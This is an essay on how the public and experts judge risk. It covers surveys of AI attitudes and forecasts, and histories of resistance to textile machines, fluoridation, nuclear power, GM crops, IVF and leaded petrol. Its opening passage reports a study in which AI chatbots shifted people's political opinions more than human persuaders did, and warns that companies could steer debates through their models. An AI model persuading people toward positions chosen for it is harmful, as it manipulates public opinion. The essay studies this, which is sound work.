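Most of the persuasion had worn off when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. This fading doesn't prove that people learned nothing, since they also forget what they learn at school. But it does mean that a poll taken soon after a burst of persuasion could record views that few people will still hold when a law takes effect.

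The findings give reason to doubt that opinion polls measure considered judgement, but they don't show that better-informed people are immune to persuasion. AI was more persuasive than humans by 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and by 7.0 points among those who knew less. The study didn't test ministers or their advisers, who hear from professional lobbyists more often than most voters do. So a government can't use these results to justify replacing the public's opinion with its own.

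The researchers also paid people to focus on a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. Outside a study, many people would close the chat window. But hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, and nobody knows whether the remaining two points would accumulate over repeated conversations.

Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI companies could influence debates by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Unlike most issues, AI regulation puts a great deal of these companies' own money at stake. If opinion on a bill to regulate AI moved suddenly, a legislator would need to know who had been talking to voters, whether what they said was true, and whether the change lasted for months.

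## Lay and expert judgements of risk compared

Specialists and laypeople often rank the same dangers differently. Psychologists began measuring the difference in the 1970s, when Americans were arguing about nuclear power.

### How people rate hazards

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 76 people in Oregon, members of the League of Women Voters and their spouses, about 30 activities and technologies. They wanted to test the engineer Chauncey Starr's claim that people tolerate much greater risks when they choose them. Participants rated each hazard's overall risk and benefit to society, then scored it on nine scales:

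- whether people run the risk by choice
- how soon the harm appears
- how well the people exposed understand it
- how well scientists understand it
- how much control people have over it
- how new it is
- whether it kills people one at a time or many at once
- whether people can think about it calmly or dread it
- how likely it is that an accident will be fatal.

Many of these scores were correlated. New hazards, for example, tended to be poorly understood. The researchers used factor analysis to replace the overlapping scores with a few underlying ones, and in later studies with more hazards they settled on two main factors. The first, dread, combines lack of control, the potential for catastrophe, fatal results and an unfair division of risks and benefits. The second, unfamiliarity, combines newness, delayed or invisible harm and poor understanding. The more people dreaded a hazard, the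 riskier they thought it was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Unfamiliarity predicted these views less well.

Slovic, Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein then compared three lay groups with 15 specialists in risk assessment, in *Rating the Risks* (1979). These are some of the ranks they reported, where 1 is the riskiest of the 30 hazards:

| Hazard | League members | Students | Business club | Experts |
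|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Smoking | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Surgery | 10 | 11 | 9 | 5 |
| Swimming | 19 | 30 | 17 | 10 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |

The experts' ratings closely followed the number of people each hazard killed in a year, with a correlation of 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation was 0.62 for League members and 0.50 for students. Squaring these figures shows that annual deaths can account for about 85% of the variation in the experts' ratings, 38% in the League members' and 25% in the students'.

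Nuclear power shows how the scheme works. League members put its risks at or near the worst end of almost every scale, rating them as involuntary, delayed, poorly understood, hard to control, new, catastrophic, dreaded and deadly. X-rays also expose people to radiation, but a patient agrees to have one, a doctor controls the dose and the benefit is obvious. League members therefore ranked nuclear power 21 places above X-rays for risk, while the experts ranked it 13 places below them.

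League members typically estimated that nuclear power caused about 20 deaths in an average year, the lowest figure for any of the 30 hazards, compared with about 28,000 for motor vehicles. For a particularly disastrous year, they typically expected roughly 100 times as many nuclear deaths, or about 2,000, which is still far fewer than they thought motor vehicles caused in an ordinary year. A minority expected tens of thousands or more. So most of them must have meant more than expected deaths by "risk".

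The comparison is weaker evidence about experts in general. Few of the 15 specialists, who included a lawyer and an economist, could have been experts on all 30 hazards. They may have known the death statistics and assumed the researchers were asking about them. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed nine studies of this kind in 2001 and found little solid evidence that experts judge risk differently from laypeople. Laypeople also disagree among themselves, as the business club's answers on nuclear power show.

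### Sunstein against Slovic and Kahan

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks that much of the gap comes from public error. In *Risk and Reason* (2002) and related work, he argues that people neglect probability when an outcome frightens them. He cites an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked students how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20 or of getting a painful but harmless electric shock:

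| Outcome to avoid | Price at a 1% chance | Price at a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

Students would pay 18 times as much to avoid a 99 percent chance of losing money as to avoid a 1 percent chance, but less than one and a half times as much when the risk was an electric shock. Someone who responds to a technology as the students did to the shock will want roughly the same protection whether disaster is likely or extremely unlikely.

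Sunstein and the economist Timur Kuran also described how alarm spreads. People who hear about a vivid case in the news conclude that the danger is common. Others take their neighbours' fear as evidence. People with doubts keep quiet to avoid seeming callous, and politicians respond to what looks like universal concern. Such fear can cause deaths. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,500 more Americans died on the roads in the year after the September 2001 attacks because people drove instead of flying.

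Sunstein's remedy is cost-benefit review by experts who have some protection from public pressure. Suppose an agency has $100 million, which would save five lives if spent on a chemical site that frightens people, or 50 if spent on safer roads. Choosing the chemical site because the public is alarmed would result in 45 more deaths than choosing the roads.

Slovic replies that experts also make value judgements when they choose what to count. Between 1950 and 1970, American coal mines became much safer per ton of coal but slightly more dangerous per miner, so a mining company and a miner's widow could each choose the measure that suited their case. A death count also leaves out whether the victims took the risk willingly and whether someone else benefited. The count is the same whether 100 people die in scattered accidents or all 100 residents of a village die together, although the second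 also destroys the village.

Experts have biases too. In one test that Slovic's team cites, seven leading engineers predicted how high an embankment would have to be before the clay beneath it gave way. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and all seven ranges missed it. If their confidence had been justified and their errors independent, all seven would have missed only about once in 128 tries. Slovic and colleagues also found that industry toxicologists judged chemicals to be safer than university toxicologists did.

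Kahan, Slovic and others argued in *Fear of Democracy* (2006), a critique of Sunstein, that fears of guns or nuclear power express a view of how society should be run, and that expert review would therefore remove a political question from politics. They drew on Kahan's evidence that people believe whatever suits their values. Sunstein answered that a belief about danger can be false whatever values produced it, and that a government should not spend money on a danger that isn't there.

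Sunstein's argument is strong for the electric shocks, because hardly anyone would defend those prices after seeing them side by side. But the League members' low estimates of nuclear deaths support Slovic, since correcting their death counts would not have changed their ranking. Cost-benefit review could include some of these values by giving more weight to deaths that people dread or never agreed to risk. In the chemical site example, each death would have to count for more than ten road deaths to justify the spending. People might disagree about that figure, but they would at least be arguing about the same one.

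### Experts and the public on AI

Specialists in 1979 could check their ratings of risk against death statistics. There are no comparable statistics for AI, and most of its possible harms lie in the future, so a disagreement between experts and the public does not show which group is mistaken.

The most detailed comparison is Pew's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), which reports surveys of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts from the second half of 2024. Pew drew the experts from a list of 8,377 people in the United States who had written papers for or spoken at 21 AI conferences, on subjects from technical research to business and ethics. About one in eight completed the survey, and of those, 74% were men and 40% were students.

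| Answer | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| Positive effect on medical care | 44% | 84% |
| Positive effect on how people do their jobs | 23% | 73% |
| Positive effect on the economy | 21% | 69% |
| Positive effect on schools | 24% | 61% |
| Positive effect on arts and entertainment | 20% | 48% |
| Positive effect on the news people get | 10% | 18% |
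| Positive effect on elections | 9% | 11% |
| AI is more likely to benefit me than harm me | 24% | 76% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 64% | 39% |
| AI is very likely to cause major harm to humans | 35% | 20% |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
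| Want more control over AI in my own life | 55% | 57% |
| Worry that government will regulate too little | 58% | 56% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | 59% | 55% |
| Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI well | 62% | 53% |

The public and the experts disagree widely about AI's benefits, but they have similar views on several of its harms and almost agree on regulation. A politician could not cite these experts as a reason to ignore the public's demand for more regulation.

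Some of the differences may reflect people's circumstances rather than disagreement. People who work on AI can expect to gain from it, so the 76% of experts and the 24% of the public who expect a personal benefit could all be right. Other differences are about facts. Only 33% of the public expected AI to reduce the number of truck-driving jobs, compared with 62% of the experts. The experts may have been more pessimistic about these jobs because they thought the technology was better: 51% of them thought AI could already drive better than people who drive for a living, compared with 19% of the public. The two groups gave nearly identical answers about jobs for cashiers and journalists.

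The experts' own circumstances may affect their views, as Slovic would expect. Among experts at universities, 60% lacked confidence in companies to use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at companies. Men were also more likely than women to expect AI to have a positive effect on the country, by 63% to 36%. With equal numbers of men and women in the sample, the experts' overall figure would have fallen from 56% to about 50%, still nearly three times the public's.

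*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports a 2024 survey of 4,260 AI researchers around the world and compares the results with earlier polls of the British public. Fewer than 1% of the researchers thought AI could have no positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. But both groups chose the same top three harms: disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime.

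When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers what one thing worried them most, only about 3% named existential risk. They treat this as a corrective to the attention such risks get. But they counted worries about controlling AI, superintelligent systems, safety in general and human disempowerment separately. Adding those categories would raise the total to at most 12%, since some answers fell into more than one category. Researchers who named another worry may also still take extinction seriously.

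### Who forecasts better

Forecasts with a date and a clear test are easier to check than attitudes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) report surveys from the spring in which three groups answered the same questions. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The table gives the median answer in each group:

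| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest software task AI will complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, in hours of expert work | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Year AI will complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Chance that AI causes an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050 | 62% | 70% | 35% |

The public expected slower progress than the other groups did and thought a major accident much less likely. Sunstein's account of public alarm would predict the opposite. Pew found that the public is more likely than experts to expect major harm, which also seems to conflict with this result, but "major harm to humans" can include lost jobs or broken relationships, while the Institute specified deaths and damage. People who think AI will improve slowly also have less reason to expect it to be running power grids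 by 2050.

The Institute's public panel may be unusual because it consists largely of people who had been especially engaged in earlier studies. In this panel, 42% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 17% in Pew's survey. The experts' figures were almost the same, at 57.5% in the Institute's survey and 56% in Pew's. The gap between experts and the public was therefore about 16 points in the Institute's survey and 39 in Pew's, so it depends heavily on which members of the public take part and how the question is asked.

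None of these forecasts has resolved yet, but the first is close to resolving. METR, an organisation that measures AI by the length of the tasks it can do, announced on 8 May that a version of Anthropic's Mythos had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, which exceeds the public's median. If no system does better by the end of the year, the public's forecast will be the closest, but the experts' forecast will be closer than the public's if the final figure is above 3 hours and 12 minutes. A higher figure seems likely, since the record had roughly doubled since the survey opened less than three weeks earlier.

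*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked forecasts that 169 experts and superforecasters made in 2022 on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. It did not assess forecasts by the general public. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, and both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave AI about a 2% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it about 9%. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

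Members of the public can also predict very fast AI progress when the question is vague. In 2023 the Sentience Institute's AIMS survey asked Americans when different kinds of AI would arrive. The median answers were two years (2025) for artificial general intelligence and five years (2028) for both human-level AI and superintelligence. The survey did not define these terms. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey gave an 80% chance that most of its panel would agree by 2100 that general AI exists, and expected this in 2050 if it happened at all. The Institute's definition required AI to outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical job. Someone who thought in 2023 that ChatGPT was already almost generally intelligent could have answered "two years" without expecting AI that capable.

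### When specialists disagree about catastrophe

A policymaker who prefers expert opinion still has to decide which experts to believe. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

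Experts' answers also depend on how a question is framed. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers when machines would outperform humans at every task, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When they asked other researchers when machines could take over every occupation, the forecast reached 50% only in 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. This inconsistency weakens the claim that ordinary people are unable to judge technology, because that claim assumes experts do better on tests like this.

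O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking for such probabilities because the results hide how uncertain and divided researchers are. That is true of a single median, but the full range of answers shows both. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Suppose one expert expects a breakthrough in 2040 and another expects it in 2060, each give or take ten years. Their disagreement and their individual uncertainty then contribute equally to the total spread. A minister who consulted only one of them would not learn that they disagreed.

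In the 2022 existential risk forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 0.4%, and the median AI expert at about 3%. The two groups have been about equally accurate on the questions resolved so far, so past accuracy does not show which group to trust on catastrophic risk. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, questions that resolve by 2030 will show whether more accurate forecasters hold different views on long-term risk.

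Policymakers can still look for measures that make sense under every serious estimate. In a world of eight billion people, a 0.4% chance of extinction amounts to 32 million expected deaths, and a 3% chance to 240 million. A safety test that removed one hundredth of the risk would prevent 320,000 of those deaths on the first estimate and 2.4 million on the second. If the test costs little, it is worth having whichever group is right. A halt of many years might not meet this standard, because it could delay medicines that would save more lives than the halt would on the lower estimate, but fewer on the higher one.

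Sunstein accepts that ordinary cost-benefit review sometimes fails. In *Laws of Fear* (2005) he proposed an "anti-catastrophe principle" for dangers whose probability nobody can estimate. Under it, regulators would focus on preventing the worst outcome while still considering what prevention costs and who pays. This brings him closer to Slovic, whose League of Women Voters respondents also gave great weight to the chance of a disaster. But the principle is hard to apply if giving up a technology could also be catastrophic, for example if advanced AI were the only way to stop an engineered pandemic.

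## Technologies the public resisted and technologies it came to accept

Fears about older technologies are easier to check than fears about AI, most of which nobody can check yet. Textile machines, fluoride in drinking water, nuclear power, genetically modified crops and in vitro fertilisation all met strong opposition when they were new, and some of their opponents' fears came true.

### Two accounts of resistance

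In *Resistance to new technology and its effects on nuclear power, information technology and biotechnology* (1995), the social psychologist Martin Bauer compares public resistance to acute pain. Pain draws a walker's attention to a problem with his foot and makes him change his step. Bauer thinks protest can similarly draw attention to a fault in a technology and push innovators to change its design or the way they introduce it. He complained that scholars had assumed resistance was bad for progress and had rarely studied its effects. In *Towards a functional analysis of resistance*, Bauer allows that resistance can also do harm, but treats the harm as secondary.

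Calestous Juma, a Kenyan scholar of innovation at Harvard, studied 600 years of disputes over new technologies and saw people defending what they stood to lose. He said in an interview with The Conversation, *When people become innovation's greatest threats*, that the loss could be of income, identity, worldview or power. Juma (2016), in *Innovation and Its Enemies*, argues that economic worries often lie behind stated fears about health, morals or the environment. He thinks tension grows when people expect a few to benefit and many to bear the risks. Businesses resist too. TWAS's *Innovation and its enemies* mentions the ice industry's alarm at mechanical refrigeration, and the World Economic Forum's *Why do people resist new technologies?* (2016) blames established industries for holding back solar and wind power.

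Both men reject the deficit model and the idea that opponents are simply irrational. Doctors once held that idea, and *Technophobia* describes the nineteenth-century diagnosis of "Siderodromophobia", a railway sickness whose symptoms included mental agitation at the sight of a passing locomotive.

Juma and Bauer disagree about whether resistance is useful. Juma calls it a problem because it may deny society a valuable technology, and says that resistance comes from perceptions rather than evidence. His remedy is to share the benefits and risks more fairly. Bauer would first ask whether the protesters had found a real fault, which they can do even if their motive is selfish. The ice industry, for example, had an obvious reason to call refrigeration dangerous, but early refrigerators did leak poisonous gases.

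### The Luddites

Between 1811 and 1816, English textile workers who called themselves Luddites broke machines in organised raids, first in Nottingham and then in Yorkshire and the north-west. They objected to low pay, child labour, bad working conditions and shoddy cloth. They knew the trade and its machinery better than most members of Parliament did. According to Bauer, who draws on the historian Adrian Randall, they opposed a particular way of using machines.

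The Luddites had almost no lawful say over the use of the machines they broke, since few workers could vote and the law banned trade unions. In March 1812, Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death. Soldiers suppressed the movement, and the authorities hanged some Luddites and transported others to penal colonies.

The fear of losing a livelihood was well founded. A handloom weaver could expect to earn about six shillings a day in 1792 but less than six shillings a week by 1826. In Bolton that year, 1,500 of the town's 6,000 handloom weavers had no work and another 1,500 had only half their usual work. The power loom and the slump after the Napoleonic Wars both contributed to these losses.

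Later generations got cheaper cloth and eventually higher wages, which is why people now use "Luddite" as an insult. The gains may well have been larger than the losses, but nobody used them to compensate the weavers who went hungry in 1826. After riots that year, some Lancashire manufacturers tried to introduce a minimum wage, but the government refused to support it.

Juma's account fits this case well. The evidence for Bauer's is thinner. Bauer credits the Luddites with delaying textile machinery in part of northern England, but a delay is not an improvement in design, and Parliament responded to the protest by making machine-breaking punishable by death.

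### Fluoride in the water

In 1942 the American dentist David Ast proposed adding fluoride to drinking water to prevent tooth decay. *Oral Health of Women and Children* quotes his hope for "mass protection" that would "not have to depend on the individual". Opponents have objected to this same feature ever since. *From Evidence to Engagement*, a 2026 study of online opposition, reports that of 14 participants, 13 described fluoridation as mass medication without consent, 13 feared harm to health or society, and 13 preferred alternatives such as voluntary fluoride treatment or cheaper dentists. The group is too small to show how common these reasons are, but it shows that one person can hold several at once.

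Many Americans, unlike the Luddites, got a vote, through local referendums on water fluoridation. Opponents won most of these in the 1950s and 1960s, but just over 40% between 1989 and 1994, according to *When public action undermines public health*. The paper also cites an anti-fluoridation group's claim that more than 150 communities in the United States and Canada have rejected fluoridation since 1990, a count that leaves out the communities that voted in favour.

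Supporters blame these defeats on misinformation. *Water fluoridation today*, a 2026 review by supporters, says that people are generally favourable once they understand that fluoride reduces decay and that major health organisations endorse it. But if a pollster gives people those facts just before asking their opinion, the result will partly measure the effect of a one-sided introduction. The review also offers a better explanation for the defeats: many people have no strong feelings about fluoride. A town with more supporters than opponents can still vote no because the opponents are more likely to turn out.

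Water fluoridation spread despite public resistance. *Community Water Fluoridation in Focus* reports that 72.7% of Americans on community water systems received fluoridated water in 2020, down from a peak in 2012. *Oral Health Care in the United States* finds that coverage ranges from under 30% in states such as Oregon to over 98% in states such as Kentucky. In 2025 Utah and Florida became the first states to ban fluoridation.

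Research has undercut the most lurid fears of the 1950s, including the idea of a communist plot. But the case for fluoridation has also weakened, because most people now get fluoride from toothpaste. A US government review in 2024 linked lower IQ in children to fluoride at more than twice the recommended level, but did not settle whether the recommended level does any harm. The objection about consent remains whatever the research on teeth or IQ shows, because a household can avoid the added fluoride only by paying for a filter or bottled water.

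Fluoridation is hard to reconcile with Juma's view that people resist new technologies to defend against loss. Dentists campaigned for fluoridation even though they stood to lose income from healthier teeth. Juma could reply that opponents feared losing power over their own bodies. But if loss includes income, identity, worldview and power, it is hard to think of an objection that wouldn't count as a defence against it.

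### Nuclear power

Austria's parliament voted unanimously in the 1960s for a nuclear power plant, and construction began at Zwentendorf, on the Danube near Vienna, in 1972. In 1976 the government launched a campaign to educate citizens about the plant's benefits and safety. It set off a public argument that led to large demonstrations in 1977. The government then put the finished plant to a referendum on 5 November 1978.

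In a 1978 referendum, Austrians voted against opening the Zwentendorf nuclear plant by 1,606,777 to 1,576,709, or 50.5% to 49.5%, on a turnout of 64%. In Vorarlberg, at the other end of the country from the plant, about 85% voted no. The plant never opened. Parliament banned nuclear power that December, and the Chernobyl accident in 1986 ended attempts to lift the ban.

Austria's 1978 nuclear referendum gave voters a real say, but it is a poor measure of what they thought about reactors. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave opposition supporters another reason to vote no. If about 15,000 of them voted no only for that reason, they decided the result. Kreisky stayed, and voters re-elected him with a larger majority six months later.

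All three options in Sweden's March 1980 referendum involved phasing out nuclear power, so Swedes who wanted to keep it permanently had no option to vote for. Sweden still runs reactors. In October 2008, Lithuanians voted on whether to keep their Ignalina plant, which had Chernobyl-type reactors. Of those who voted, 91% wanted to keep it, but turnout was below the legally required 50%. The plant closed under the terms on which Lithuania had joined the European Union. People who depended on a reactor for most of their electricity apparently judged it differently from people who had never used one.

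Accidents moved opinion sharply. CBS News, at first with The New York Times, has asked Americans since the 1970s whether they approve of building more nuclear plants:

| Date | Most recent major accident | Approve |
|---|---|---|
| July 1977 | – | 69% |
| April 1979 | Three Mile Island, the month before | 46% |
| 1986 | Chernobyl, that April | 34% |
| July 2008 | Chernobyl, 22 years before | 57% |
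| March 2011 | Fukushima, that month | 43% |

These changes could be a sensible response to news. A person who had believed that a meltdown was practically impossible should have changed her mind in 1979. But approval also recovered after long periods without an accident, as one would expect if people judge a danger by how easily they can remember an example. In 2025, 14 years after Fukushima, Gallup found that 61% of Americans favoured nuclear energy.

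Austria built a coal-fired power station at Dürnrohr, close to the unused Zwentendorf reactor. Coal smoke has killed far more people per unit of electricity than reactors have, so by that measure the reactor's opponents were probably wrong to prefer coal. A reactor of the same design ran in Bavaria from 1979 to 2011 without a serious accident. Opponents could answer that they never asked for coal, and that three decades without a disaster are weak evidence about the risk of one they expected to be rare.

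Nuclear power is Bauer's best case. He argues that protest raised safety standards above anything the industry had envisaged. By 1980 a unit of nuclear electricity cost 5.7 times as much as in 1968, which Bauer attributes at least partly to public scrutiny. In 1990 the industry expected less than a quarter of the output for the year 2000 that it had expected in 1977. Bauer admits that other things affected the industry. His framework is also hard to refute because it can describe nearly any outcome, since an effect that harms the industry may still count as useful to society.

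### Genetically modified crops in Europe

American GM soya began arriving in Europe in 1996, months after the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people. Exporters had mixed the GM soya with ordinary soya, so shoppers could not avoid it. That same year, British supermarkets began selling clearly labelled purée made from GM tomatoes, which sold well until the shops withdrew it in 1999. The contrast suggests that choice mattered to public acceptance, although the purée was also cheaper than ordinary purée and went on sale before the controversy peaked.

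Europeans worried that GM crops would harm their health and wild plants and insects, and would let a few companies control the food supply. They knew little about genetics. In a 1996 European Commission survey, only about 35% correctly rejected the statement that GM tomatoes contain genes but ordinary tomatoes do not. Swiss voters rejected strict limits on genetic engineering in a 1998 referendum, then approved a five-year moratorium on growing GM crops in 2005. Most other Europeans got no vote, though Britain held a public debate called GM Nation in 2003.

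European governments gave way to public opposition to GM crops and food. Several of them blocked new approvals from 1999 to 2004. A 2015 law allowed each EU country to ban cultivation on its own territory, and more than half did so. Even after more than a decade of eating and debating GM food, many Europeans had not grown used to it. In the European Commission's 2010 survey, 70% of people called it fundamentally unnatural and 61% did not want anyone to encourage its development.

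The fear that GM crops harm people's health has little support. In 2016 the US National Academies reviewed the research and found no evidence that GM crops on the market were riskier to eat than ordinary ones. The fear about farming has more support, because weeds that resist the weedkiller glyphosate have spread where American farmers relied on crops designed to survive it.

Self-interest explains less of the resistance to genetically modified crops than Juma's admirers suggest. TWAS attributes resistance to pest-resistant crops partly to farming interests with close ties to the pesticide industry. That makes sense for a crop that needs less insecticide, but it fits the soya less well, because Monsanto both developed the soya and sold the weedkiller to spray on it. Juma's explanation of the opposition in Africa is more persuasive. He told The Conversation that much of it came from a feeling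 of exclusion, since companies had developed the crops without local input.

Europe had plenty of food, so it could refuse GM crops with little harm to itself. Poor farmers whose harvests fail would lose more from the same refusal, and they had no part in Europe's decision.

### In vitro fertilisation

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) means fertilising an egg outside the body and placing the embryo in the womb. Commentators often cite it as proof that people get used to what first disgusts them. In 1969 a Harris poll found that most Americans thought test-tube babies were "against God's will". Louise Brown, the first child conceived through IVF, was born on 25 July 1978. Gallup interviewed 2,684 American adults from 4 to 7 August and found that 60% favoured the procedure and 28% opposed it (Kiefer, 2003, *Gallup Brain*). 53% said they would use it themselves if they wanted a child and could not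 otherwise have one.

Center for Genetics and Society's *Happy birthday Louise* argues that the public welcomed the first IVF birth at once, and that the story of initial resistance followed by acceptance rewrites history. The polls can't settle this because Harris and Gallup asked different questions, and someone may think IVF offends God without wanting to deny it to a childless couple. The tone of the press isn't a reliable guide to public opinion either. Time's *The first test tube baby* quotes a London newspaper editor who predicted "baby farms" and "mass-produced kids" in the same weeks when most Americans approved of IVF.

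Specialists were no more welcoming of IVF than the public. *Robert Edwards*, a history of the scientist who helped develop it, describes 10 to 15 years of mostly hostile reactions from scientists and doctors. Britain's Medical Research Council refused to fund the work in 1971. In *Women Do Not Want Test-Tube Babies*, a 1966 New Zealand newspaper article, the doctors disliked the idea as much as the women did.

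Americans learned about IVF quickly. The Ethics Advisory Board's *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979) reprints Gallup's report, which found that 93% of adults had heard of the first IVF birth two weeks after it happened. Of these, 42%, or about 39% of all adults, could explain exactly what the doctors had done. People evidently can learn about a technology when the story interests them.

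Gallup's question was flawed because it gave people only one reason to oppose IVF, that it was "not natural", and one to favour it, that it would help couples who could not otherwise have a child. In a paper for the Ethics Advisory Board, the ethicist LeRoy Walters ranked 12 objections and issues by how often they appeared in writing on the ethics of IVF. The risk to the child came first, the moral status of the embryo second and naturalness ninth.

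Evidence has largely resolved the worry about the risks of IVF. More than a million IVF babies had been born by 2003. *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology* reports that Australian support for IVF for infertile married couples rose from 77% in 1981 to 86% in 2001. Gallup's *Americans Back IVF; Divide on Morality of Destroying Embryos* reports that 82% of Americans called IVF morally acceptable in May 2024.

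The objection about embryos has persisted. In the same Gallup poll, 49% thought it moral to destroy frozen embryos left over from IVF and 43% did not. AP-NORC's *Most support protecting access to IVF* (2024) found that a quarter of adults favoured banning the destruction of such embryos, about a third opposed a ban and four in ten had no preference. That February, Alabama's Supreme Court had ruled that embryos count as children under state law. Evidence that IVF produces healthy babies can't resolve this disagreement, because people disagree about the value of an embryo, not the safety of the treatment.

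This part of the story supports Bauer. Walters noted in 1979 that doctors could avoid most of the problem by fertilising one egg at a time and freezing the rest unfertilised. Doctors took decades to learn to freeze eggs reliably. Cromer explains in *Embryo Personhood's IVF Problem* that American clinics still commonly create several embryos and freeze those they do not transfer. Clinics mostly did not adopt the design change the objectors had pointed to, and the dispute came back in court 45 years after Walters wrote.

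IVF also had little effect on people who disliked it, since a couple who thought it unnatural could choose not to use it. Fluoridation is different because a town that votes for it changes everyone's water.

### Harms that people accepted

The public did not revolt against leaded petrol. General Motors and its subsidiaries promoted the additive in the early 1920s, and drivers bought it. The danger was already visible in the factories. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* describes a group of workers at a refinery in Bayway, New Jersey, where 80% of the group developed convulsions and five died. Production stopped briefly and then resumed.

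In April 1925 the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that lead poisoning would "come on so insidiously" that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* recounts the warning and the federal hearing that followed in May. Henderson's prediction held for about half a century. When the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed a health-based limit in 1972, the official in charge struggled to find scientists who would support it in public, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* reports that leaded petrol, at its peak, raised the lead in airborne particles to between 100 and 2,600 times the natural level. It damaged children's brains and killed adults through heart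 disease and strokes. The last country to sell it for cars stopped in 2021.

Asbestos has a similar history. British factory inspectors had documented the lung disease it caused by 1930, and the government regulated factory dust the following year. Builders went on putting asbestos into homes and schools, and Britain did not ban it completely until 1999. The cancers asbestos causes often take 30 years or more to appear.

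Neither material took anybody's job or offended anybody's beliefs, and both were immediately useful. The harm was slow, invisible and hard to trace to its cause. Bauer compares public resistance to pain, and some of the worst diseases are painless until late, though he did not stress this point. A lack of protest is therefore weak evidence that a technology is safe. It is also weak evidence of consent, since the children who breathed the exhaust had not chosen to and their parents did not know the risk.

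### What a handful of cases can show

Disputes over technology often become famous because of how they ended, so famous cases can't show how often the public is right. Measuring that would require a list of technologies drawn up before anyone knew the outcomes, including the thousands that people accepted without harm and those that disappeared after protests.

Public opposition can help regulators find harmful technologies even if it is usually mistaken. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 new technologies are seriously harmful, and that the public opposes 100 of the 1,000, including 20 of the harmful ones. Only a fifth of the technologies it opposes are harmful, but that is still a much higher share than among those it accepts, where 30 of 900, or about 3%, are harmful. A regulator with time to investigate only 100 technologies would find 20 harmful ones by choosing those the public opposes, compared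 with an average of five by choosing at random. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

Successful opposition also makes it hard to find out whether it was needed. No one can say for certain what would have happened at Zwentendorf. If protesters made reactors elsewhere safer, as Bauer believes, the industry's good record is partly their work, and the industry's defenders can't use it to show that the protesters were foolish.

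The claim that the public was wrong about a technology can mean several things. People who expected IVF to produce damaged children made a forecast that turned out to be false. The belief that an embryo deserves protection is a value judgement, which evidence about the health of IVF children can't refute. Whether the Luddites were wrong depends on whose losses count, because a historian who adds up everyone's gains over a century will reach a different answer from one who asks what happened to the weavers.

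### When the worst failure cannot be corrected

Societies could reverse all of these decisions, at least in part. A town can stop adding fluoride to its water, and governments eventually took lead out of petrol, though this could not undo the deaths it had caused, and much of the lead is still in the soil. Some researchers fear that a failure of advanced AI could leave nobody able to correct it.

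IVF won people's trust by producing healthy children, and nuclear power lost some of it through accidents that most of the world survived. The public could not safely come to accept AI through experience in the same way if a single accident could leave no chance to recover. A long run of good results would then be weaker evidence of safety, because a rare disaster would probably not have happened yet. Resistance that began only after the damage would also be useless. Bauer found that public controversy in Europe began about 20 years after the first commercial nuclear plants, and after 8 to 10 years for biotechnology. Concern about AI rose much faster, within months of ChatGPT's release, but the earlier people object, the more they must rely on guesses.

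The history of false alarms is less reassuring than it seems. If four out of five alarms are false, whether to heed them may depend on whether society could recover from the harm in the fifth case. The historical record also could not contain a correct warning of human extinction, because no one would be left to record it. Anyone alive to check would find that every past prediction of extinction had been wrong, however high the risk had been.

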